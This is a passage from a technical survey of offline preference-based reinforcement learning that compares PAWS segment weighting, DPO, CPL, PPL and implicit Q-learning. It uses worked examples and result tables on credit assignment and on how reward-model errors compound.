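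PAWS had a smaller lead over its competitors than over its own single-step version. At 500 preferences, it beat Preference Transformer, which fits a transformer to the labels and then applies offline reinforcement learning, by 5 points. At 50 preferences, the two scored nearly the same, and both versions of PAWS did worse than plain imitation on three of the ten tasks. The effective sample size may partly explain these weaker results, because it was set to 10% of the dataset, which at 50 preferences amounts to the segments from five preferences. In a separate test on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 preferences, but a much larger share worked best with 50.

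On each locomotion task, one of the two PAWS versions earned the highest return at both label counts. With 500 preference labels, the lead over the best other method ranged from 4% on Ant, a four-legged robot, to 33% on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Taranovic and colleagues also tested whether the policies ranked individual actions in the same order as the expert policy. They took 1,000 segments per task and ranked the actions in each segment by their probability under the expert policy, then ranked them again using a learned policy. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.22 with whole-segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights.

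The difference favours PAWS, but a correlation of 0.22 is still low. On a task of sweeping an object into a container, the correlation was 0.00, although PAWS succeeded in 74% of attempts in the main test. A policy can evidently do well on these tasks without ranking steps the way the expert does. Since PAWS gives all the actions in a segment the same weight, any agreement with the expert's ranking within a segment must come from actions that also appear in other segments, or from the policy network's generalisation.

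Ten people who had not worked on the paper each labelled 50 pairs for two tasks, and each seed used one person's labels. In the door-opening task, the MLP version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for imitation. In the button-pressing task, the transformer version of PAWS succeeded 57% of the time and Preference Transformer 55%, a difference well within the margin of error. These trials didn't compare PAWS with its own single-step version, so they don't test the diagnosis directly.

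### How long should the segments be?

If the problem comes from dividing a total among steps, it should grow with segment length. Taranovic and colleagues varied the length from one step upwards. With one-step segments, the two kinds of weights are identical. With longer segments, the single-step version performed sharply worse, with most of the decline occurring by a length of about 16, while PAWS remained much more stable. The researchers doubled the number of labels whenever they halved the length, to keep the amount of training data roughly equal. Longer segments therefore had fewer labels as well as a harder credit assignment problem, but this was also true for PAWS.

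A second experiment changed only how the policy learner used the model. The researchers trained a transformer once on 500 preferences between 64-step segments, then calculated the weights over shorter and shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78.2% with all 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8, which is close to the 63% for single-step weights. The labels and the fitted model stayed the same, so the drop came from calculating the weights over shorter pieces.

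The shortest possible clips aren't necessarily the best ones for judges to compare. *LEMUR* (2026), which studies online learning with several objectives, tried segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 queries per teacher. Longer segments worked better, possibly because they gave the reward model more context. For a fixed number of labels, longer segments also show the learner more steps, but if the number of steps is fixed instead, shorter segments allow more labels. Knox and colleagues suspected a trade-off of this kind, because longer segments make credit harder to assign but cover more combinations of events. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) found that segments could be too short or too long, both in an error bound and in a small experiment with an online method.

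Long segments can also make a one-bit label less informative. When the probability of a positive label is a sigmoid function of a segment's total reward, a very high or very low total makes the label almost certain, so the learner can't tell a large total from a larger one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tested this in a 24-step task by dividing each trajectory into 1 to 24 equal segments. Shorter segments made one-bit labels more informative, in line with a theoretical penalty that grows exponentially with segment length. When the learner saw each segment's actual total, the number of segments made little difference.

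### Did the data favour whole segments?

The four policies in the PAWS experiments differed greatly in skill, succeeding in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts on the door task. Each segment came from one policy, so its actions tended to be good or bad together, and the segment's score was a good guide to each action. The earlier calculation with 64 steps also assumed that the steps in a segment are similar in quality. If step quality instead varied independently, even a perfectly measured total would have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ with the quality of any one step.

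Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better with independent noise. The data for *Contrastive Preference Learning* were closer to that case because they came from partly trained policies with random noise added to the actions. Taranovic and colleagues consider operators who differ in skill more realistic, as when several people control a robot remotely. This is plausible for a pooled dataset, but a skilled operator can still make one bad move in a good attempt.

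The simulated judge may have made whole-segment comparisons look even better. It was the best of the four policies, and it preferred the segment whose actions it was more likely to take. This favoured its own segments, so a model could rank many pairs correctly by recognising that policy's style. A quarter of the data came from this policy, which succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts across tasks, so finding and copying its segments would work well. A soft actor-critic expert's log-probabilities measure the optimal advantage in theory, but *Contrastive Preference Learning* found that they disagreed with other estimates of it and used a different estimate for its labels.

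Weighting whole trajectories can help even when there is no credit assignment problem. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, gave offline algorithms the true reward of every step. The datasets were mostly random behaviour with a small share of good trajectories. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the average behaviour in their data, which here was poor. The researchers sampled trajectories with weights that grew exponentially with return, which substantially improved imitation learning and three offline reinforcement learning algorithms. When only 5% to 10% of the trajectories were good, the results matched training on expert data alone. On 30 standard datasets with more good trajectories, the weights made little difference.

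Some of the gain from PAWS may therefore come from concentrating on the best policy's data. Testing single-step weights based on the true advantages would help separate the two explanations, but Taranovic and colleagues compared only learned weights. Their length experiment gives some support to the original diagnosis. Single-step weights performed well when the labels compared single steps and worse when the labels compared longer segments, although the number of labels also changed.

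PAWS avoids relying on credit for single steps but doesn't recover it. If the records contained only LL and RR, it would favour RR and copy the bad second action along with the good first one. In a clip where a robot fumbles and then opens a drawer, it would give the fumbling as much weight as the pull. Taranovic and colleagues describe segments that mix good and bad actions as a limitation, and suggest learning a separate adjustment for each step while still training on whole segments.

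## What happens when a policy is trained on comparisons without learning values?

PAWS still fits a scoring function to the labels before it trains a policy. Other methods skip this step and fit the policy to the labels directly, without a reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known such method for language models, and researchers now also use it on tasks with many steps. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents on about 21,000 pairs of whole trajectories.

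### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one trained to imitate good examples. The aim is to earn a high return without moving far from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \left( r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} \right)\right].$$

On average, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two policies, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference.

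The original derivation treats a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

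The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. If the judge preferred $A$ to $B$ in each pair, the DPO loss is

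$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t\in A}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t\in B}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right).$$

This is the logistic loss of an ordinary reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the estimated reward $\hat r$. A label still constrains only the sums over the two segments, and the loss has the same gradient with respect to the log-ratio of every step in a segment.

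### Why the policy already contains values

Treating a response as one action hides the question of credit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore repeated the derivation one token at a time. With the KL penalty, and with no chance in the transitions, the optimal values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

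The value $V^*$ is a soft maximum. It is close to the highest $Q^*$ when $\beta$ is small and close to the reference policy's average when $\beta$ is large. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

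Each log-ratio is thus an optimal advantage, which is also the true reward after shaping with $\Phi = V^*$. Adding up the steps of a complete trajectory cancels every value except the one at the start, because nothing remains to be earned after the end:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V^*(s_1).$$

Two trajectories from the same starting state share $V^*(s_1)$, so the difference between their summed log-ratios is exactly the difference between their returns.

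The two-step L/R example illustrates this. If the reference policy chooses L and R with equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the value at the start is 1.98, and the optimal policy chooses R with probability 0.95 at step one and 0.27 at step two.

| Trajectory | Log-ratio, step one | Log-ratio, step two | Sum | Return minus 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | −2.36 | 0.38 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LR | −2.36 | −0.62 | −2.98 | −2.98 |
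| RL | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RR | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The argument requires deterministic transitions, and text generation has them because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to any task with deterministic transitions and describes DPO as implicitly minimising the error in the Bellman equation.

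Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also looked for credit assignment in a trained model. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a model trained with DPO on whole summaries changed mainly at the altered words. This example is encouraging but hand-picked, and the researchers call for a larger study. In a separate test, they searched for responses the model considered likely, keeping five candidate texts at a time. According to the identity, this is equivalent to searching for high reward. The search raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own by 10–15%, but keeping more candidates produced very long summaries and worse results.

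### A critic would make the same mistake

DPO has no critic (a separate network that estimates values), and the identity shows that it doesn't need one for its step scores to be Bellman-consistent. But the same is true of every policy, including bad ones, because any policy is optimal when its own log-ratios are used as the rewards. Bellman consistency alone therefore isn't enough to determine which of the policies that fit the labels assigns credit correctly.

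If DPO trains on the two operators' data, LL and RR, its loss is minimized when the log-odds in favour of R add up to 2 across the two steps. Training that starts at the coin-tossing reference and adjusts each step separately reaches log-odds of 1 at each step. The policy then chooses R with probability 0.73 both times and earns 1.46 on average, while the best policy under the same KL penalty earns 2.59. A reward model fitted to the same data gives R a reward of 1 at each step, and calculating exact values from it under the same penalty produces the same policy as DPO.

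Lacking a separate critic is therefore not in itself the defect. Jia and colleagues extend their guarantees for learning from trajectory labels to DPO, in tasks with deterministic transitions where several trajectories can share a state. The extension requires an extra assumption that every policy under consideration has a summed log-ratio within a fixed bound on every trajectory.

### Contrastive preference learning

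Contrastive preference learning (CPL) adapts the idea to robot control, where researchers usually compare short segments. The DPO identity holds only for trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end. For a segment that starts at $s_1$ and ends at $s_{k+1}$, the scaled log-ratios add up to the return plus $V^*(s_{k+1}) - V^*(s_1)$, and these values differ between segments.

CPL avoids the problem by assuming that the judge compares regret. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for keeping the policy random, whose weight is $\alpha$. Under this objective the optimal advantage is simply $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, and the loss becomes

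$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(A,B)}\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{t\in A}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \;-\; \lambda\,\alpha\sum_{t\in B}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the regret model with advantages written as log-probabilities. Raising both sums by the same amount then leaves the margin unchanged, so a policy can fit the labels perfectly while favouring actions absent from the data. *Contrastive Preference Learning* therefore sets $\lambda$ below 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, raising both sums by 1 increases the margin by $0.5\alpha$, which draws the policy towards actions in the data, both good and bad.

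The assumption about the judge matters. If every step carries the same penalty, a judge who compared returns would rate walking towards a goal and walking away from it equally, and the CPL loss would pull the policy towards treating both directions as equally good.

The original experiments compared CPL with preference-based implicit Q-learning (P-IQL), a value-based method that fits a reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning on it. On six robot-arm tasks with labels based on estimated regret, CPL did better on five when each segment appeared in only one comparison. When both learned from camera images, CPL trained 1.6 times faster with less than a quarter of the parameters, though their success rates were similar on most tasks with the same sparse labels. Results were mixed with human labels on simulated walking robots. CPL scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one dataset for a one-legged hopper,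 but 48 to P-IQL's 72 on a two-legged walker's data from many stages of training. The paper suggests that the person who labelled the walker's data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging regret. CPL also did worse than segment weighting in the later tests of PAWS.

### When chance decides the outcome

DPO runs into trouble when the same action can have different results. The Bellman equation then contains the expected value of the next state, but a recording contains only the state that occurred. The identity gains a term for luck:

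$$\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V^*(s_1) - \sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The judge sees $R(\tau)$, which includes the effects of luck, while the policy's log-ratios depend only on its choices. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a discounted version of DPO and assumes deterministic transitions so that the same terms cancel.

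The error can reverse a decision. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns 10 one time in five and loses 1 otherwise. The risky action is worth 1.2 on average. A Bradley–Terry judge who sees one attempt at each almost always prefers a win to the safe outcome, but prefers a loss to it only 27% of the time. Overall, the judge prefers the risky attempt in 42% of comparisons. DPO with a fair-coin reference and $\beta = 1$ therefore trains a policy that chooses the risky action 42% of the time, while the best policy under the same KL penalty would choose it 77% of the time. More labels don't help, because DPO's loss averages the judge's preferences instead of the returns. A reward model can score the win and the loss separately because they are different states, and value learning can then average those scores. But, as in the earlier gamble, the reward model would need a great many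 labels to measure how much better the win is.

CPL still works when transitions are random if the judge actually compares regret, because the link between advantages and log-probabilities in each state doesn't depend on transitions being deterministic.

### Recordings that nobody compared

Both losses use only labelled segments, so an unlabelled recording adds nothing to them, although it may show how to get from one good stretch of behaviour to another. The usual workaround is to train a classifier on the human labels and use it to label more pairs, which is how CPL was trained with only 100 or 500 human comparisons. This adds labels, but the loss still doesn't use the transitions to estimate where an action leads.

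Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, built a method around those transitions. It first learns, without any rewards or labels, how often each policy in a large family will visit each state and action in future. If $M^\pi(s,a;s',a')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $(s',a')$ after taking $a$ in $s$, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a;s',a')\,r(s',a').$$

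The visit counts satisfy their own Bellman equation, so the method can learn them from unlabelled data by TD learning. It then needs the comparisons only to select the right member of the family, and further training adjusts the networks to the task.

Yang and colleagues compared it with DPPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences, and with Shin and colleagues' reward-model pipeline. Each method had 2,000 comparisons from a simulated judge, and the recordings came from exploration that wasn't aimed at any task. The table shows average returns over the four tasks in each group.

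| Tasks | DPPO | Reward model, then offline learning | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 276 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 631 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 337 | 571 |

The direct method came last in every group, but the reward-model pipeline barely beat it on Walker despite using all the unlabelled transitions and being able to choose which pairs to have labelled, so access to the transitions is evidently not enough. Another version of Yang and colleagues' method kept the pre-training but used an ordinary reward model to guide the rest. It averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, so much of the gain probably came from the pre-training, which used no labels.

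With human labels, the newer method's advantage was less consistent. DPPO outscored it 76 to 70 on a pen-turning task with a small dataset of human demonstrations, but the newer method led 89 to 75 on a second version of that task and 71 to 50 on pressing a button.

### Whose behaviour did the judge see?

A preference label also depends on who was in control. For example, a robot might be able to reach a room through a narrow doorway or by a longer corridor. An expert operator gets through the doorway quickly, but a novice hits the frame. Someone comparing the novice's attempts will therefore prefer the corridor, while someone comparing the expert's will prefer the doorway. The outcome at the doorway depends on skill, which the new policy might acquire, but a learner that pools these labels without knowing who was driving will treat the outcome as chance.

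Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch, and their policy-labelled preference learning (PPL) labels each segment with the policy that produced it. CPL scores an action by its optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, whereas PPL uses $Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\mu$ is the labelled policy, which also chose the actions that followed.

This seems to require two value functions, but both can be written in terms of policies. Under CPL's objective, a state where $\mu$ makes one choice and an optimal policy then takes over is worth $V^*$ minus $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Adding these losses along the path that $\mu$ follows gives

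$$Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\left(\log\pi^*(a\mid s) - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\right]\right).$$

The result also holds when transitions are random. In the doorway example, the second term attributes the novice's crash to the novice's later steering, so the crash isn't blamed entirely on the choice of route.

In practice PPL averages $\log\mu(a\mid s) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the next $L$ steps of the recorded segment instead of running $\mu$ again from every step. With $L = 0$ the method is CPL. The probabilities under $\mu$ are fixed, so they change the margin between two segments and therefore how strongly the pair affects training. Later actions also count for more, because each appears in its own term and again in the terms of the steps before it. Neither change identifies the action that decided the label.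 The correction accounts for which policy produced a segment, but credit within the segment still comes from a formula based on position.

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on recordings from the original CPL experiments, made by policies that succeeded about half the time. They also built a mixed dataset by adding recordings from policies with a 20% success rate. In the "dense" condition, the judge compared every segment with every other; in the "sparse" condition, each segment appeared in only one comparison. The table shows the reported success rates, in percent, averaged over six robot-arm tasks. The imitation baseline copied preferred segments.

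| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One skill level, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed skill, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed skill, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and data. Against P-IQL, which learns values, it won 14 and lost 10. PPL's higher averages are due in large part to a bin-picking task, where it succeeded in 84% of attempts on the mixed, sparse data and P-IQL in 48%. P-IQL did better on the door-opening task with all four datasets. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

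In this table, CPL lost to P-IQL in 23 of 24 combinations and did worse than imitation on average. This is surprising because the CPL paper reported the opposite on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues prepared the simulated judge differently and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. If that explains the difference, CPL's original lead depended on unusually clean labels.

An offline learner often doesn't know who produced each recording. When it doesn't, PPL treats each segment as coming from a separate policy that chose its actions with probability 1. This reduced performance only slightly when the recordings came from one skill level, but much more when skill levels were mixed, which is where the correction matters most. The labels came from an expert's critic, following the CPL procedure, so the experiment doesn't test whether human judgements depend on who produced the recording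 in the way PPL assumes.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, extend the correction to text. Transitions in text generation are deterministic, but the problem remains when someone judges an unfinished chain of reasoning, because the judgment depends on how they expect it to continue. A strong model may recover from a poor start when a weak one would not. Their method keeps the DPO log-ratio and subtracts the same kind of KL term. They report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data.

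### Whole episodes or single steps: a retrieval task

Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) applied DPO and value learning to the same offline task in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*. In the United States, some medical procedures need an insurer's approval in advance, and the rules are scattered over many documents. An agent has to gather enough of the rules to decide a request. At each step it retrieves one of ten candidate passages or stops, with a limit of 20 steps. Each retrieval gives a reward of −0.1, and the final reward is +1 if the passages lead to the right decision and −1 otherwise. The requests were synthetic, and a rule-based program decided them using passages from a collection of 186.

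The training data were 2,000 episodes from simple strategies, such as always retrieving three or five passages. The researchers trained conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning on the true rewards. CQL is a TD method that lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. For DPO, they labeled the episode with the higher return in each pair as preferred, without using a judge. They then paired the actions of the two episodes step by step. The table gives results on 200 new requests.

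| Method | Accuracy | Average return | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on single steps | 92% | −0.12 | 10.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92% | −1.06 | 20.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 92% | −1.06 | 20.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | +0.01 | 3.4 |
| Always five passages | 62% | −0.26 | 6.0 |

DPO matched CQL's accuracy in about half the steps. However, behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards, also reached 92%. Like CQL, it read until the limit, so this accuracy isn't evidence of good credit assignment. Sharifullin and colleagues think CQL suppressed stopping because it appears only once in each recorded episode. When they doubled the penalty for a retrieval, CQL stopped after 14.9 steps on average and still reached 91.5%.

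Implicit Q-learning achieved a higher return than DPO, although Sharifullin and colleagues call DPO the strongest policy overall. Return was the task's objective, and implicit Q-learning sacrificed a lot of accuracy because wrong decisions reduced the return little compared with reading. Value learning produced both the highest return in the comparison and, tied with imitation, the lowest.

The researchers moved to single steps because, they write, DPO on whole episodes could not extrapolate beyond the 3 to 8 steps of the training episodes. They give no accuracy, return or step count for that version, so the size of the difference is unknown. The two losses do behave differently. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-ratio of the winner's action at step $t$ minus that of the loser's. For one pair of episodes, the losses are

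$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\delta_t\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_t\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_t).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a pair has differences of 4, 0 and 0 at its three steps. The loss on whole episodes depends on the sum of these differences, which is already large, so its gradient with respect to each one has a magnitude of only about 0.02. The single-step loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.5 for each of the last two. It keeps training every step until the winner's action is clearly more likely, which may explain why it worked better here.

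The single-step loss credits every action in the better episode, whether or not it helped. If the records contained only LL and RR, it would push towards R at both steps, and it would keep pushing after the summed loss had reached the right total. Sharifullin and colleagues acknowledge that good episodes may contain steps that aren't good in themselves. The single-step version also trained on episodes no longer than the whole-episode version did, so its success at 10.6 steps must come from how the network generalises to longer searches, which the researchers didn't examine.

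## What does value learning do with rewards estimated from comparisons?

In the retrieval task, conservative and implicit Q-learning used the true rewards. A learner that has only comparisons runs the same algorithms on its reward model's estimates, $\hat r$.

### TD learning without unseen actions

The simplest offline version of Q-learning adjusts $Q$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

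where the average is over recorded transitions and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including actions that nobody recorded there. The network has to guess the values of those actions, and the maximum tends to select a guess that is too high. An online learner would try the action and find out. An offline learner copies the error into the value of the step before, and then into the step before that.

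Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, took the unseen actions out of the calculation. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fits a separate function $V(s)$ to the values of the recorded actions in each state, leaning towards the better ones. With $u = \bar Q(s,a) - V(s)$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\;u^2\Big],$$

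where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. When $\kappa$ is 0.5, this is ordinary squared error and $V$ is the average. When $\kappa$ is 0.9, a $V$ that is too low for some action costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves up towards the best recorded action. Suppose a state has two recorded actions, equally common, with values 0 and 1. $V$ then settles at exactly $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest value of any recorded action, though the fitting also becomes harder.

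IQL then updates $Q$ by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

This second loss is an ordinary squared error, so it averages over the possible next states. If IQL also favoured high values here, it would give an action credit for a lucky outcome. Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighted by $\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$. None of the three steps needs the value of an unrecorded action. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses IQL as a component and gives 0.7 as the typical $\kappa$.

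### Stitching with correct rewards

In the two-step example, one operator recorded LL and the other RR, and R's true reward is 3 at step one and −1 at step two. When IQL is trained on these true rewards, with $\kappa = 0.9$ and no discounting, L is worth 0 and R is worth −1 at step two, so $V$ is −0.1. At step one, R is therefore worth $3 - 0.1 = 2.9$ and L is worth −0.1. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the policy gives R about 8,100 times the weight of L at step one, and L about 20 times the weight of R at step two. It chooses R and then L about 95% of the time, although neither operator demonstrated that sequence.

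This works because both operators pass through the same second state. After the second operator's opening move, the learner could therefore do what the first operator did in that state. If the two recordings shared no states, the learner could combine them only by generalising between similar states.

In a task this short, $\kappa = 0.5$ would lead to the same choices. The choice of $\kappa$ matters more in longer tasks, where a plain average includes all the bad moves that followed a good one. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze, using one optimal recording and 99 random ones. When they fitted the average value of the recorded behaviour, the values faded too quickly with distance from the goal and produced a poor policy. With $\kappa = 0.95$, the values came close to the optimal ones.

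IQL was also tested on Ant Maze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The four datasets for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal recordings. On those, IQL averaged 57 points and conservative Q-learning averaged 36. A method that improved only once on the recorded behaviour scored almost nothing, as did Decision Transformer, which doesn't learn values. On nine locomotion datasets with many good recordings, all these methods scored about the same. Stitching therefore helps a lot when good complete recordings are scarce, at least when the rewards are true.

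### What the Bellman equation adds

The comparisons between LL and RR show only that R's two rewards add up to 2. The table shows the results of value learning with three reward estimates that fit those comparisons perfectly. In each case, value learning uses the highest recorded value at each state.

| Estimated reward for R, steps one and two | Values of R and L, step one | Values of R and L, step two | Path chosen | Predicted return | True return |
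|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 (correct) | 3, 0 | −1, 0 | RL | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | RR | 2 | 2 |
| −1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 0 | LR | 3 | −1 |

The values in every row satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so a learner can't use it to choose between the rows. Rearranging the equation shows why:

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Any estimated rewards have a matching value function, from which one can calculate the same rewards again. The transitions show which state follows each action, but they aren't evidence about which step earned the reward, because a drawer slides the same way whether the judge was rewarding the pull or the fumbling before it. The recordings may contain other hints, such as habits of skilled operators that suggest what they were trying to do, but the Bellman equation doesn't use them.

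TD learning does solve the problem of delay. If the reward model correctly credits the moment when the drawer opens, TD learning passes that credit back to the reach and the grasp that made it possible, even in recordings that nobody compared. But it also passes back misplaced credit, so if the reward model credits the fumbling, the policy learns to get into positions from which it can fumble. As before, errors that amount to potential-based shaping do no harm. Some losses fit a value function directly to the compared pairs, which changes how the labels enter the calculation, but the pipeline described here uses the labels only before value learning starts.

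### How small errors grow

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an exact formula for how errors in a value function affect its prediction of a policy's return. The mistake is the average Bellman error over the steps that the policy visits, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the values fit the estimated rewards perfectly, their Bellman error under the true rewards is simply $\hat r - r$, so the formula becomes

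$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the true expected return, $\hat J$ is the predicted return, and $d^\pi$ is how often $\pi$ visits each step, with later visits discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards that are too high by 0.1 on average make the prediction too high by 10. Without discounting, the errors along the path add up.

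Fitting the labels encourages reward errors of opposite sign to cancel on the segments that the judge compared, but they may not cancel on a new path. In the last row of the table, the reward for R is 4 too low at step one and 4 too high at step two. These errors cancel in RR, so its total is right. LR contains only the second error, so its predicted return is 4 too high.

Value learning tends to select paths whose rewards are overestimated, because it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with two equally good actions, and each estimated reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On a path fixed in advance, the errors partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 7 in the total. A learner that takes the higher estimate at every step overestimates its return by about 28. This doesn't reduce the true return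 when the actions are equally good, but if one is slightly worse, the learner will often choose it.

IQL protects against large errors in the estimated values of unrecorded actions, but not against a reward model that overestimates a recorded action. Raising $\kappa$ to make stitching possible also moves $V$ closer to the highest estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

### A stitched path that is worse than a recorded one

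*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a six-state task. An agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$, moves to $s_3$ or $s_4$ and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The dataset contains four paths, $s_1$–$s_3$–$s_5$, $s_1$–$s_4$–$s_6$, $s_2$–$s_4$–$s_5$ and $s_2$–$s_4$–$s_6$. The best possible path from $s_1$ is $s_1$–$s_3$–$s_5$, which is in the dataset.

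The true reward for moving from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 2, but the reward model estimates 3. A value learner can combine the move from $s_1$ to $s_4$ in one recording with the move from $s_4$ to $s_5$ in another. The extra point makes this stitched path look better than $s_1$–$s_3$–$s_5$, so the learner takes it and earns less true reward.

The labels don't correct the estimate. In the four comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, the move from $s_4$ to $s_5$ occurs only in $s_2$–$s_4$–$s_5$, which wins both of its comparisons, so overestimating the move makes the reward model fit those labels slightly better. If the other estimates are correct, though, an error of 1 can reverse the choice between two paths only when their total rewards differ by less than 1, so the mistake loses less than 1 in reward. On a longer task, the losses from many such mistakes could add up.

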